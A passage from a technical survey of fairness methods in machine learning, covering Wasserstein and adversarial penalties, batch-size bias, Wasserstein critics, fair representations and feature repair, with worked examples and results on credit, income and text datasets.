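The experiments used data on 34,003 people from the Tennessee part of the American Community Survey, with income above $50,000 as the label, and Communities and Crime, where the model predicts the crime rate itself. The table shows the best of 100 random settings for each method, judged by a combined score that gives accuracy three quarters of the weight and fairness one quarter. Accuracy on the income task is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For crime it is the mean absolute error, where lower is better.

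| Task | Accuracy measure, before / after | Gap in points, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Income, demographic parity by sex | 77.3 / 75.6 | 18.5 / 1.4 |
| Income, equalized odds by sex | 77.3 / 77.4 | 22.7 / 3.1 |
| Income, demographic parity by ethnicity | 76.9 / 76.3 | 20.2 / 4.2 |
| Crime rate, largest gap at any threshold | 9.0 / 13.3 | 67.0 / 9.7 |

The income results are strong, but a competing method that trains a grid of reweighted models reached a slightly smaller gap for sex, 0.9 points, at a lower accuracy of 74.2. The advantage of OT-FairBoost therefore depends on how much weight one gives to accuracy. The income gaps are also for yes-or-no decisions, so they don't measure whether the score distributions agree at other thresholds. Only the crime task measures this. W2 fell there by 95%, from 30.1 to 1.4, but a gap of almost 10 points remained at the worst threshold.

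On FairJob, an advertising dataset with more than a million rows, the gap between the two groups' positive prediction rates fell only from 1.35 to 1.30 percentage points, while their ratio rose from 0.81 to 0.94. The model must therefore have made positive predictions far more often. The higher of the two rates, which equals the gap divided by one minus the ratio, rose from about 7% to about 23%. As with the network on Adult, the ratio alone would make the correction look more successful than it was.

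### Equalized odds and credit scoring

A small change turns any of these penalties into one for equalized odds. Instead of comparing everyone in group a with everyone in group b, we compare people who have the same true label:

W1(a, b among Y = 1) + W1(a, b among Y = 0)

For scores between 0 and 1, the first term is the average gap in true positive rates over all thresholds, and the second is the same average for false positive rates. Dropping the second term gives a penalty for equal opportunity. Suppose the two higher scorers in each group of the six-person example repaid and the lowest defaulted. The first term is then the average of |0.5 − 0.7| and |0.8 − 0.9|, which is 0.15, and the second is |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.10.

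Risser and colleagues' variant for errors compares the groups' distributions of squared prediction errors without separating the labels. Equalized odds doesn't make the groups' error rates equal when base rates differ, although they state that it makes them equal. In the earlier lending example, with base rates of 80% and 60%, equalized odds holds but the error rates are 14% and 18%. This variant is better suited to making a classifier work equally well for both groups, as a manufacturer testing a camera might want, than to achieving equalized odds.

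*findr* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) applies the conditional W1 penalty to credit scoring. Lenders like logistic regression because they can read its coefficients, so findr keeps a linear part and adds a neural network for whatever the linear part can't express. A projection step removes from the network's last layer everything that a weighted sum of the ordinary features could reproduce, so the network can't absorb effects that the coefficients should capture. The penalty applies to the final probability of default. findr computes the penalty by sorting, but the paper's printed formula evaluates each quantile at the wrong end of its interval, so taken literally, it would count each group's lowest score twice and leave out the highest.

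In a simulation, such a model was trained with the penalty on data for 10,000 people with six features. One group's values of the first feature were higher by 1 on average. As λ rose, that feature's coefficient shrank towards zero, and the others changed relatively little.

They then used eight public credit datasets, dividing people into those aged 25 or under and those over 25. The next table gives the AUC for four of these datasets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

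| Dataset | Logistic regression, λ = 0 / 0.1 | Neural network, λ = 0 / 0.1 | findr, λ = 0 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit Default | 0.722 / 0.718 | 0.777 / 0.772 | 0.774 / 0.774 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 / 0.669 | 0.856 / 0.833 | 0.850 / 0.849 |
| UK Credit | 0.712 / 0.709 | 0.729 / 0.726 | 0.722 / 0.725 |
| Vehicle Loan | 0.631 / 0.595 | 0.638 / 0.500 | 0.641 / 0.611 |

A penalty weight of λ = 0.1 was nearly harmless in most cases but made the neural network useless on Vehicle Loan. Larger weights did more damage. On Taiwan, findr's equalized-odds distance fell from about 0.08 to nearly zero at λ = 2, but its AUC had already dropped to 0.665 at λ = 1. PAKDD 2010, a dataset of 50,000 applicants, began with a distance of only about 0.025, and removing it caused one of the largest increases in prediction loss among the eight datasets.

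### Why small batches mislead

Mini-batches work for the prediction loss because it is an average over people. The average gradient over all possible batches therefore equals the gradient on the full data, and the errors cancel over many updates. A Wasserstein distance is not an average over people, and its upward bias in small samples doesn't cancel.

Suppose half the people in each group score 0.4 and the other half score 0.6, so the true W1 distance between the groups is zero. In a batch with one person from each group, W1 is 0.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.1.

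The same thing happens when the true distance is positive. Each batch has an optimal transport plan. Averaging these plans over all possible batches gives a valid plan for the whole population, with a transport cost equal to the average batch cost. The optimal population plan has the lowest cost of any valid plan, so the average batch cost is at least as high as the true one. This argument also covers W2², which the proof by Rychener and colleagues does not.

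The bias depends on the model, so it affects training in a way that a constant bias would not. In the example, the model can reduce the batch penalty to zero by giving everyone a score of 0.5, even though parity already held. Batch penalties therefore reward a model for squeezing scores together, which makes it worse at distinguishing between people. If scores in both groups are uniform between 0 and 1, the average W1 is about 9 points in batches with 25 people per group and about 27 points in batches with two per group, although the true distance is zero.

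This may have contributed to the neural network's collapse on Vehicle Loan, since Medina-Olivares and colleagues chose from batch sizes between 32 and 256. They did not test for it, and a simpler explanation is that the network, with an AUC of 0.64, had little accuracy to lose by giving everyone the same score.

### Distances without the bias

Rychener and colleagues prove that two other penalties do allow unbiased gradients: the squared maximum mean discrepancy and the squared L2 distance between the groups' cumulative curves. The squared L2 distance is the average squared parity gap over all thresholds, so it is zero exactly when W1 is. It also has a form that uses only pairs of people:

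L2² = E|S_a − S_b| − ½ E|S_a − S_a′| − ½ E|S_b − S_b′|

where S_a′ and S_b′ are the scores of a second person from each group. Every term is an average over pairs, and a batch can estimate such an average without bias as long as nobody is paired with themselves.

For the six scores in the training example, the average distance across groups is 0.311, and the average distance between two different people is 0.4 within each group. The unbiased estimate is 0.311 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.089. If we wrongly include the zero distance between each person and themselves, we get 0.044, the actual squared distance between these two samples. The unbiased estimate has to be able to fall below zero for its errors to cancel, even though a squared distance is never negative.

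The estimate needs at least two people from each group. When data arrive as a stream, the method of Rychener and colleagues keeps extending a batch until it has them. The batch size then depends on who arrives, which biases the prediction loss, so they reweight some of the people in the longer batches to correct it. The gradient of the combined objective is then unbiased, provided that the loss and the kernel are smooth except at isolated kinks and their gradients aren't too extreme. With suitable step sizes, training converges on average to a point where the objective is flat, though not necessarily to the best model. With a fixed dataset, there is no need to extend or reweight batches, because one can draw a set number of people from each group.

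One test of the correction used artificial data whose pattern changed every 2,000 people. With the biased gradient and a target batch size of 4, the loss stopped improving after about 500 people and remained high. With batches of 50, it kept falling, but slowly. The unbiased gradient did well with batches of 4. On a drug-use dataset with 1,413 people in the training set, batch size strongly affected the results of the biased version but hardly affected those of the unbiased one. These tests used the squared L2 distance, so they show that the bias can matter but not how large it is for a Wasserstein penalty.

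The sorted-score penalty did about as well as an older penalty based on the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed form of transport cost. On COMPAS, the area under the curve of accuracy against unfairness was 0.661 for the sorted-score penalty and 0.666 for the older one, but training took 10 seconds instead of 38 minutes. Some of that difference comes from the Sinkhorn computation, which single scores don't need because sorting them solves the transport problem exactly.

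### Remedies for Wasserstein users

Someone who prefers W1, perhaps because it is an average parity gap, can avoid most of the bias by computing the distance on the full dataset instead of within a batch. Jiang and colleagues do this at each training step, and OT-FairBoost does it in each boosting round. This is computationally practical for logistic regression and trees.

Among these methods, Risser and colleagues' use of separate samples is the best remedy for neural networks. Once we know both full distributions, each person's exact derivative depends only on their own score and its rank. The full gradient is a sum over people, so a random batch estimates it without bias. However, the network has to score a large part of the dataset before every update, which takes a lot of computation for images.

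Larger batches also reduce the bias, but halving it takes batches four times as large. Comparing each group with a fixed target, as Jiang and colleagues do, removes the noise from one side of the comparison, which reduces the bias by about 30% when the two groups are the same size.

The size of the smaller group usually limits how accurately a batch can estimate W1. In Give Me Some Credit, 2% of the 150,000 applicants are 25 or younger, so a random batch of 256 contains about five of them. Even if both groups had the same uniform score distribution, the average W1 in such a batch would be about 14 points. Sampling 128 people from each group would reduce this to 4 points, but one then has to reweight the prediction loss so that young applicants don't dominate it.

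Equalized odds makes the problem worse because it splits each group again by label. About 11% of the young applicants in Give Me Some Credit defaulted, so a batch of 256 contains 0.6 young defaulters on average, and 56% of batches contain none. The penalty term for defaulters is undefined in those batches. In most of the others, the score distribution of young defaulters is estimated from a single person.

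Small cells also make the finished model hard to evaluate. Thomas Loan, the second smallest of the eight credit datasets, has 1,225 applicants, and its test set contains about nine young defaulters. Changing the penalty or batch size can't fix this shortage. Medina-Olivares and colleagues suggest that such small numbers may be why the results for their two smallest datasets vary so much as λ changes.

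### Choosing the weight

No value of λ is right in general, because the loss and the distance have different units. For instance, adding up the losses instead of averaging them multiplies the appropriate λ by the number of people. A weight from one paper is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another model or dataset. Risser and colleagues found 0.00002 a good weight for the digits and 0.0035 to 0.0055 for CelebA, while Shilova and colleagues searched between 0.1 and 20.

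Risser and colleagues find the right scale for λ by first training for several epochs (passes through the data) without the penalty. They then measure the average gradients of the loss and of W2², and set λ to their ratio times a factor between 0.1 and 1. On Adult, they also adjusted this factor after every epoch, lowering it by 10% if accuracy was under 75% and otherwise raising it by 10% if the ratio of approval rates was under 0.85. The accuracy limit has to suit the dataset. Rejecting everyone in Adult already gives about 75% accuracy, so this rule would have allowed a nearly useless model.

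The safest procedure is to train models with a range of penalty weights and compare them on data not used for training. On the Tennessee data, the parity gap fell steadily as the weight λ rose and accuracy declined only slightly, so a user could pick almost any compromise between the two. On CelebA and Vehicle Loan, a small increase in λ could ruin the model, and a search with widely spaced values could miss the useful range. Each comparison should include the overall approval rate as well as the parity gaps at relevant thresholds, since a better ratio can come from more approvals.

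## Training against an adversary or a Wasserstein critic

Sorting gives an exact Wasserstein distance only when each person has a single score. The representations inside a neural network are lists of numbers, often hundreds long, and such lists have no natural order. Adversarial training can handle both scores and representations, because it replaces the distance formula with an adversary that learns to guess people's groups from either one. If the adversary guesses well, the scores or representation still carry information about the group.

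### The two-player objective

Let the predictor, the model that scores people, have parameters θ, and let the adversary have parameters φ. The predictor's loss L_P(θ) measures errors about repayment, and the adversary's loss L_A(θ, φ) measures errors about the group. L_A depends on θ because the adversary reads the predictor's output. The objective is

minimize over θ, maximize over φ: L_P(θ) − λ L_A(θ, φ)

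Maximizing over φ makes the adversary as accurate as possible, while minimizing over θ improves the predictions and makes the adversary less accurate. In practice, training usually alternates between the two models, taking one or a few gradient steps on each while the other stays fixed.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, changed the predictor's step. Let g be the gradient of L_P with respect to θ, and h the gradient of L_A with respect to θ. Their update subtracts a small multiple of

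g − proj_h(g) − αh, where proj_h(g) = (g·h / h·h) h

from the predictor's weights. The last term raises the adversary's loss. The middle term, the projection, removes the part of g that points along h.

A model with two weights shows why the projection matters. Suppose g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.2. Without the projection, the direction is g − αh = (2.8, 1). A small step against it lowers both the predictor's loss and the adversary's, so the scores reveal more about the group. With the projection, the direction is (−0.2, 1). Per unit of step size, a small step against it raises the adversary's loss by 0.2 and still lowers the predictor's loss by 0.4.

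The formula removes this component even when it would have been useful. If g = (−3, 1), an ordinary step lowers the predictor's loss and raises the adversary's. The projection cuts the reduction in the predictor's loss from 10 to 1.6 per unit of step size.

The adversary's inputs and training data determine which kind of fairness the training targets. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalized odds, it receives the score and the true label Y. If base rates differ, Y alone helps predict the group, so the predictor can only keep the score from adding information beyond Y. This is what equalized odds requires of scores. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with Y = 1. In each case it receives the score before thresholding, so full success would give parity at every threshold.

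Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with artificial data in which a feature u is higher by 1 on average in group 1 than in group 0. An ordinary logistic regression assigned a weight of 0.7 to u and 0.7 to the group. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the weights were 0.6 on u and −0.6 on the group. The negative weight cancels the advantage that u gives group 1. Deleting the group from the features could not have done this.

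They also trained a logistic regression for equalized odds on Adult. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Women, before / after | Men, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% / 6.5% | 9.2% / 7.0% |
| True positive rate | 55.1% / 55.4% | 63.3% / 56.5% |
| Share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% / 11.8% | 25.4% / 21.9% |

The remaining differences in error rates are small enough to be due to chance. But high-earning women gained almost nothing. The true positive rates converged because the men's rate fell by 7 points, and most of the extra positive predictions for women were wrong. A parity gap of 10 points remains because a much larger share of men than women in the data earn over $50,000.

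### From representations to scores and back

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) introduced this kind of training to fairness research. An encoder turns a person's features into a representation, one network predicts the label from it, and an adversary predicts the group from it. A fourth network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the original features, which keeps the encoder from discarding information that other users might need. On Adult and on hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes patients, the method gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than an earlier method that represented people by clusters.

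In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) approach the problem from particle physics, where a classifier's output should not depend on some unknown experimental condition. Their adversary takes only the classifier's score as input. It can predict a distribution instead of a category, so the method also covers continuous attributes such as age. They note that an accurate classifier whose scores are independent of the attribute may not exist.

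*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) returned to representations to handle cases such as a company selling data to lenders whose plans it does not know. If no adversary can predict the group from the representation, no lender can build an unfair model on it, whether through indifference or on purpose. An adversary applied only to one model's scores does not stop lenders from building other, unfair models from the data.

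They tested this on insurance records of over 60,000 patients, grouped by whether they were above or below 70. They trained an encoder for equalized odds on one health index, froze it, and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten other medical conditions. These classifiers were the fairest of five approaches on seven of the ten conditions. Their distance from equalized odds was on average about 20% smaller than that of models trained on the raw data. An adversary that saw only scores and labels did about as well as a simple fairness penalty, and neither made the representation much fairer for new tasks.

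The choice of criterion also matters for representations. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) gives results for the method of Madras and colleagues with its adversary trained for each criterion in turn. In the table, the equalized-odds distance is the sum of the gaps for the two labels, and the equal-opportunity gap covers people with Y = 0, as Madras and colleagues define it.

| Adversary trained for | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds distance | Equal-opportunity gap |
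|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| Equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

Training for demographic parity nearly achieved it but left an equalized-odds distance of 0.244. Only 0.027 of this comes from people with Y = 0, so the groups' true positive rates must differ by about 22 points.

### What a perfect adversary measures

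Suppose an adversary guesses "group a" whenever the score lies in some set B, and "group b" otherwise. Its balanced error is the average of its error rates in the two groups:

½ [1 − P(S in B | a)] + ½ P(S in B | b) = ½ [1 − (P(S in B | a) − P(S in B | b))]

The best adversary chooses B to make the difference in the inner brackets as large as possible. The largest possible difference is the total variation distance, so

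lowest balanced error = (1 − total variation) / 2

del Barrio and colleagues state this result for features, and it holds equally for scores and representations. In the earlier lending example with approval rates of 78% and 66%, an adversary that sees only the decisions does best by guessing the first group for everyone approved. It is wrong about 22% of that group and 66% of the other, which averages to 44%, or (1 − 0.12)/2.

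Madras and colleagues use this connection to bound the parity gap of any classifier built on the representation. The proof works because an adversary can always copy the lender's decision rule. If the rule approves 78% of one group and 66% of the other, an adversary that copies it has error rates of 22% and 66%. These add up to 88%, and one minus that sum is the 12% parity gap. The best adversary does at least as well, so one minus the sum of its error rates is at least as large as any lender's parity gap.

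Most adversaries minimize log loss instead, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Louppe and colleagues show that the best attainable log loss is the conditional entropy H(A | S), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the score is known. With two equally large groups and logarithms to base 2, a standard identity gives

H(A | S) = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence

A perfect log-loss adversary thus makes the predictor minimize its own loss plus λ times this divergence. The divergence is very small when the distributions are close. For approval rates of 78% and 66%, it is 0.013 bits. The adversary's log loss would be 0.987, compared with 1 for pure guessing, so a developer watching the loss could easily overlook the 12-point gap.

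Log loss is even less suitable when group sizes are unequal. If 2% of applicants are young, an adversary that always predicts a 2% chance of youth already has a low log loss, and the few young applicants contribute little to its training. Madras and colleagues therefore average the adversary's absolute error within each group, then add the averages. In their tests on Adult, this gave better accuracy than log loss at small parity gaps, although they note that absolute error can be hard to optimize. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes a version for equalized odds that uses the balanced error to train a separate adversary for each of the two true labels.

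### Information the adversary misses

Any one adversary gives only a lower bound on total variation. If it predicts the group with a balanced error of 40%, total variation is at least 0.2. If it does no better than chance, the bound is zero, but another adversary might do better.

The adversary that Zhang and colleagues used on Adult can detect only some differences between groups. It sharpens the score around 0.5, which suits decisions at that threshold, and then applies a formula like logistic regression. Suppose two groups have equal base rates and, for either label, half of the first group score 0.3 and half 0.7, while half of the second score 0.1 and half 0.9. The average sharpened score is 0.5 in both groups however strong the sharpening, so the adversary can't use it to tell the groups apart. Yet a threshold of 0.8 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

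More flexible adversaries can fail as well. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained neural networks on about 160,000 tweets per dataset to predict either a tweet's sentiment, labeled by its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the encoder's representation. After this training, they froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to make the same prediction as the adversary. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50%.

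| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% throughout, which suggested that the attribute was gone. In the sentiment task, it guessed race correctly 49.0% of the time, but the attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 new tweets. With balanced groups, an accuracy of 56% means that total variation is at least 12 points, and 63.1% means at least 26. Using the attacker's guesses as decisions would produce parity gaps of that size.

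Overfitting does not explain the difference, because attackers also succeeded on the tweets that the encoder had trained on. A likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from a representation that keeps changing, whereas the attacker trains on a finished one. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the tweets for which attackers consistently guessed the writer's race correctly. They suggest that rare words appear in too few training steps for the network to remove their association with a group.

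They then tried to strengthen the adversary. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but larger adversaries did not help there. The results were worse when race and sentiment were correlated, with 80% of one sentiment class coming from one racial group. The attacker's accuracy was 60.6% after standard adversarial training and between 63.8% and 69.4% with larger adversaries. No setting removed the attribute completely in every task.

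Madras and colleagues got more encouraging results on health records. A new classifier guessed the age group from their representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a representation without fairness training and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. Fairness training therefore removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over that baseline. The same tests show that a low maximum mean discrepancy can be misleading. One representation had a discrepancy of only 0.000034 between the groups, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, yet a new classifier still guessed the age group with 78.7% accuracy.

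*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) also concludes that a strong adversary may uncover bias after training against a weak one, and proposes training against several adversaries of increasing strength. Even so, if the strongest available network fails to uncover bias, that does not prove that every other attack would fail.

Certified representations aim to supply that proof by restricting the encoder so that the best possible adversary is known. One way is to have the encoder assign each person to one of a few cells and discard all other information. The best adversary then predicts, for each cell, the group with the larger share of its members there, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares. Only sampling error remains to be bounded. With ten equally common cells and 1,000 people per group, chance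 produces an apparent total variation of about 5 percentage points between identical groups. The restriction also reduces accuracy, because a lender cannot distinguish between two applicants in the same cell.

### Weak gradients and unstable runs

A better adversary measures the distance between the groups' score distributions more accurately but can be useless for training. Suppose everyone in group a scores 0.9 and everyone in group b scores 0.1, and the adversary estimates the probability of group a as σ(k(s − 0.5)), where s is the score and σ is the logistic function. At a score of 0.9, the slope of the adversary's log loss has size k × σ(−0.4k), which is 0.18 when k = 10. Further training increases k and moves the adversary's estimates closer to 0 and 1. At k = 50 the slope is only 0.0000001, so small changes in the scores barely change the adversary's loss, and the predictor has almost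 no gradient to learn from.

Edwards and Storkey note that an adversary that is too good gives weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives uninformative ones. They sometimes paused the adversary when its accuracy rose above a limit such as 90%, and paused the other networks when it fell below a limit such as 60%. This helped in some runs.

The second difficulty is that the two models can circle the solution without reaching it. Let x be the difference between the groups' mean scores and y the weight that the adversary puts on the score. The adversary changes y to increase xy, while the predictor changes x to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles about every 140 steps. If they alternate, they keep circling it. A developer who stops such a run at an arbitrary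 moment may get a model that favours either group.

Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "often touchy", since poor settings make it diverge quickly. On the Adult dataset, their first models often came closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They fixed this by increasing α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps while reducing the predictor's step size. Elazar and Goldberg could not train the main task with ten adversaries, and a single adversary with a weight of 5 reduced sentiment prediction to chance.

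The proofs do not rule out such failures. Zhang and colleagues show that if training converges, the adversary gains nothing from the score, but they assume a loss that is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is usually not true for neural networks. Louppe and colleagues likewise do not prove convergence when the adversary takes a limited number of steps between the predictor's updates.

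### The critic

A Wasserstein critic addresses the weak gradients. Instead of estimating the probability that a person belongs to group a, it assigns each score s a number f(s), and its aim is to make the average of f as different as possible between the groups. The only restriction is on how steep f can be. For any function f with a slope f′, a group's average can be written in terms of its approval rates:

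E[f(S) | a] = f(0) + ∫ f′(τ) P(S > τ | a) dτ

with τ running from 0 to 1. Subtracting the same expression for group b gives

E[f(S) | a] − E[f(S) | b] = ∫ f′(τ) × (signed parity gap at τ) dτ

If the slope must stay between −1 and 1, the best choice is a slope of 1 wherever group a has the higher approval rate and −1 wherever group b does. Every gap then counts as positive, and the integral is the area between the groups' cumulative curves. Therefore

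W1 = largest value of E[f(S) | a] − E[f(S) | b] over all f with slope between −1 and 1

This is the dual form of W1, also known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. It holds for representations too, where f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that f(z) and f(z′) never differ by more than the distance between z and z′.

A penalty on the difference in mean scores is equivalent to a critic that can only use f(s) = s. In the earlier example, where one group has four people at 0.4 and one at 0.9 and everyone in the other group scores 0.5, this critic averages 0.5 in both groups, so the penalty is zero. The best critic, f(s) = |s − 0.5|, averages 0.16 in the first group and 0 in the second, a difference equal to W1.

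Training pushes the score s of each person in group a against the slope of the critic f by f′(s)/n, where n is the group's size, and pushes scores in group b the opposite way. With an exact critic, these pushes are the same as those from the sorted W1 penalty. They don't vanish when the groups are far apart. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.1, the best critic has a slope of 1 all the way between them.

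For a single score, sorting is simpler, but the critic may have an advantage with small batches. When the critic f is fixed, the penalty is a difference between two averages over people, so a batch can estimate its gradient without bias. This helps only if the critic was trained on enough people. A critic fitted fully to each batch has the same upward bias as sorting within the batch.

The circling problem remains. The xy example was in effect a critic with a variable slope. Limiting that slope to between −1 and 1 stops the critic from growing without bound but doesn't make the two models settle.

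### Keeping the slope within its limit

Without a limit on the slope of the critic f, multiplying f by a larger number could make the measured difference arbitrarily large. The oldest way to limit a neural network's slope is weight clamping. After every training step, the algorithm resets any weight outside a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of the range. The resulting limit on the slope depends on the network's architecture.

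A critic that takes one score as input might have 100 ReLU hidden units, which output zero below some point and rise in a straight line above it. Each unit contributes a slope of at most 0.01 × 0.01, so the critic's slope is at most 0.01 and its estimate is at most 0.01 × W1. With 200 hidden units, this limit doubles and so does the effective weight of the penalty, so a penalty weight that works with one critic can be wrong for another.

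Clamping also makes the critic more sensitive to some differences than to others. The critic reaches its maximum slope only when every hidden unit pushes in the same direction, which makes f a straight line. A V-shaped function such as |s − 0.5| falls on one side and rises on the other, so half the units must serve each side and the slope can be only half as steep. This critic's estimate can reach 0.0016 for two groups that differ by a uniform shift of 0.16, but only 0.0008 for two groups with the same mean whose difference in spread gives a W1 of 0.16, as in the example with four people at 0.4. Functions that change direction twice get at most a quarter of the full slope. Clamping therefore makes a simple critic somewhat closer to a comparison of means, although a larger or deeper network is less restricted.

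The usual alternative is a gradient penalty, which measures the critic's slope at sampled points and adds a term to the loss when the slope departs from the limit of 1. The critic can then take a wider variety of shapes, but it may be too steep between the sampled points. If its slope reaches 1.5, its estimate can be up to 1.5 times the true distance, and the excess may change between training steps.

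An incompletely trained critic underestimates W1, because every function that respects the slope limit gives a lower bound on it. The estimate can be close to zero even when the groups still differ. If the finished model outputs a single score, one can check it by sorting the scores, but for a representation the only practical check may be another critic or attacker, which can also miss differences between the groups.

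### Critics for representations

In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019), one network encodes each person's features as a representation, and a critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations. Training then reduces that distance. The paper builds on a 2012 result by Dwork and colleagues and tests the method on four real-world datasets, with tasks that include credit risk.

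The underlying argument is short. Suppose a lender's model turns a representation z into a score, and its slope never exceeds L. Moving a person a distance d in the representation then changes their score by at most L × d. Any plan that moves one group's representations onto the other's also moves the scores, so

W1 between scores ≤ L × W1 between representations

If the groups' representations are 0.01 apart and the slope limit L is 1, the average parity gap is at most 1 percentage point. The slope limit also means that people with similar representations get similar scores, which is a form of individual fairness as long as the encoder gives similar people similar representations.

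This guarantee is weaker than one based on total variation, but a developer who accepts it gets usable gradients from the critic. The guarantee covers only lenders whose models are not too steep, and an ordinary neural network can be very steep. With L = 20, the same distance of 0.01 allows an average gap of 20 points. No value of L covers a yes-or-no decision, because the decision jumps at its threshold.

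Serrurier, Loubes and Pauwels (2019) compared the two kinds of training directly. According to a review by del Barrio and colleagues, they built W1 constraints for both demographic parity and equalized odds into neural networks that could take images or tables as input and produce categories, numbers or images. The review reports that, on fairness benchmark datasets, the Wasserstein version did better than a fair support vector machine and similar networks trained with the Jensen-type or GAN losses of ordinary adversaries. Loubes also co-wrote the review, so its assessment is not independent.

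### Text without group labels

Developers often don't know which groups the people in their training data belong to, or may not be allowed to record them. In *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023) use a critic with very few group labels. They first train a network to predict the group from a text, then freeze it. Its internal representation, z_s, stands in for the missing group labels. A second network, with representation z_y, predicts the text's label.

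Here the critic compares two kinds of pairs (z_y, z_s) instead of two groups. Genuine pairs take z_y and z_s from the same text, and shuffled pairs take them from different texts. The Wasserstein distance between genuine and shuffled pairs is zero only if z_y and z_s are independent. Penalizing this distance therefore pushes the label predictor to stop using information that the group predictor uses.

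They tested the method on two datasets. Bias in Bios has 257,000 short biographies for training, and the task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has. Moji has 100,000 training tweets in African American or Standard American English, and the task is to predict sentiment. The inputs to both networks came from BERT, a pretrained language model that stayed fixed. The fairness score is 100 minus a typical gap between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points, so 100 means no gap. Leakage is the accuracy of a new classifier that predicts the group from z_y.

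On Moji, the method reached 75.2% accuracy and a fairness score of 91.4, compared with 61.2 for the least fair model in the comparison. On the biographies, it reached 82.4% accuracy and a fairness score of 89.0. The group predictor there identified gender with 99% accuracy after training on only 1% of the data.

It could even learn from another dataset. After training on generated sentences instead of biographies, it identified gender in the biographies with 98.1% accuracy, and the final model had 82.2% accuracy and a fairness score of 88.9. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) extends this idea by using simple or toy datasets to learn about the protected attribute. The approach still needs some labelled texts, and it depends on the attribute appearing in similar ways in both datasets. Leteno and colleagues tested the transfer only for gender and give no guarantee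 that it works elsewhere.

The leakage results show how far the critic was from enforcing independence. On Moji, they changed with the penalty weight as follows.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.2% | 91.4 | 86.9% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 93.4 | 81.1% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 92.1 | 81.6% |
| 20 | 68.6% | 92.1 | 84.1% |

A new classifier predicted the author's dialect from z_y correctly more than 80% of the time at every penalty weight, though it could have done no better than guessing if z_y were independent of dialect. Raising the penalty weight from 5 to 20 reduced task accuracy without reducing leakage. The critic was presumably too weak to find the remaining dependence, so a heavier penalty on its estimate could not remove it. Leteno and colleagues clamped the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01. They also tried newer ways of limiting its slope, including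 the gradient penalty, but all of them performed poorly.

A fair classifier and a representation without group information are also different goals. When Leteno and colleagues applied the critic to the networks' final outputs instead of their last hidden layers, leakage on Moji fell to 64.5%, but the fairness score dropped from 91.4 to 70.2. A classifier can have similar true positive rates in both groups while its representation reveals the group, because its last layer may ignore that information. This is good enough for a company that deploys the classifier itself, but it would not be safe to give the representation to someone else, who could train a new last layer that uses the group information.

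## Repairing the data or the finished scores

Penalties and adversaries require access to the training algorithm. Lenders and data providers without that access can still change a model's input data or output scores.

### One feature at a time

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) repairs each numerical feature separately. The method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's original value with the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint.

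Their invented example uses scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 625. People keep their rank within their group, so the repaired scores can still separate stronger applicants from weaker ones.

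After this repair, no single feature reveals a person's group, but several features together still can. Suppose income and savings are each either low (0) or high (1). In group a, half the people have (0, 0) and half have (1, 1). In group b, half have (0, 1) and half have (1, 0). Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. Yet a lender that approves everyone whose values sum to more than 1.5 approves half of group a and nobody in group b. Feldman and colleagues' fairness proof covers one feature and does not extend to several features repaired separately.

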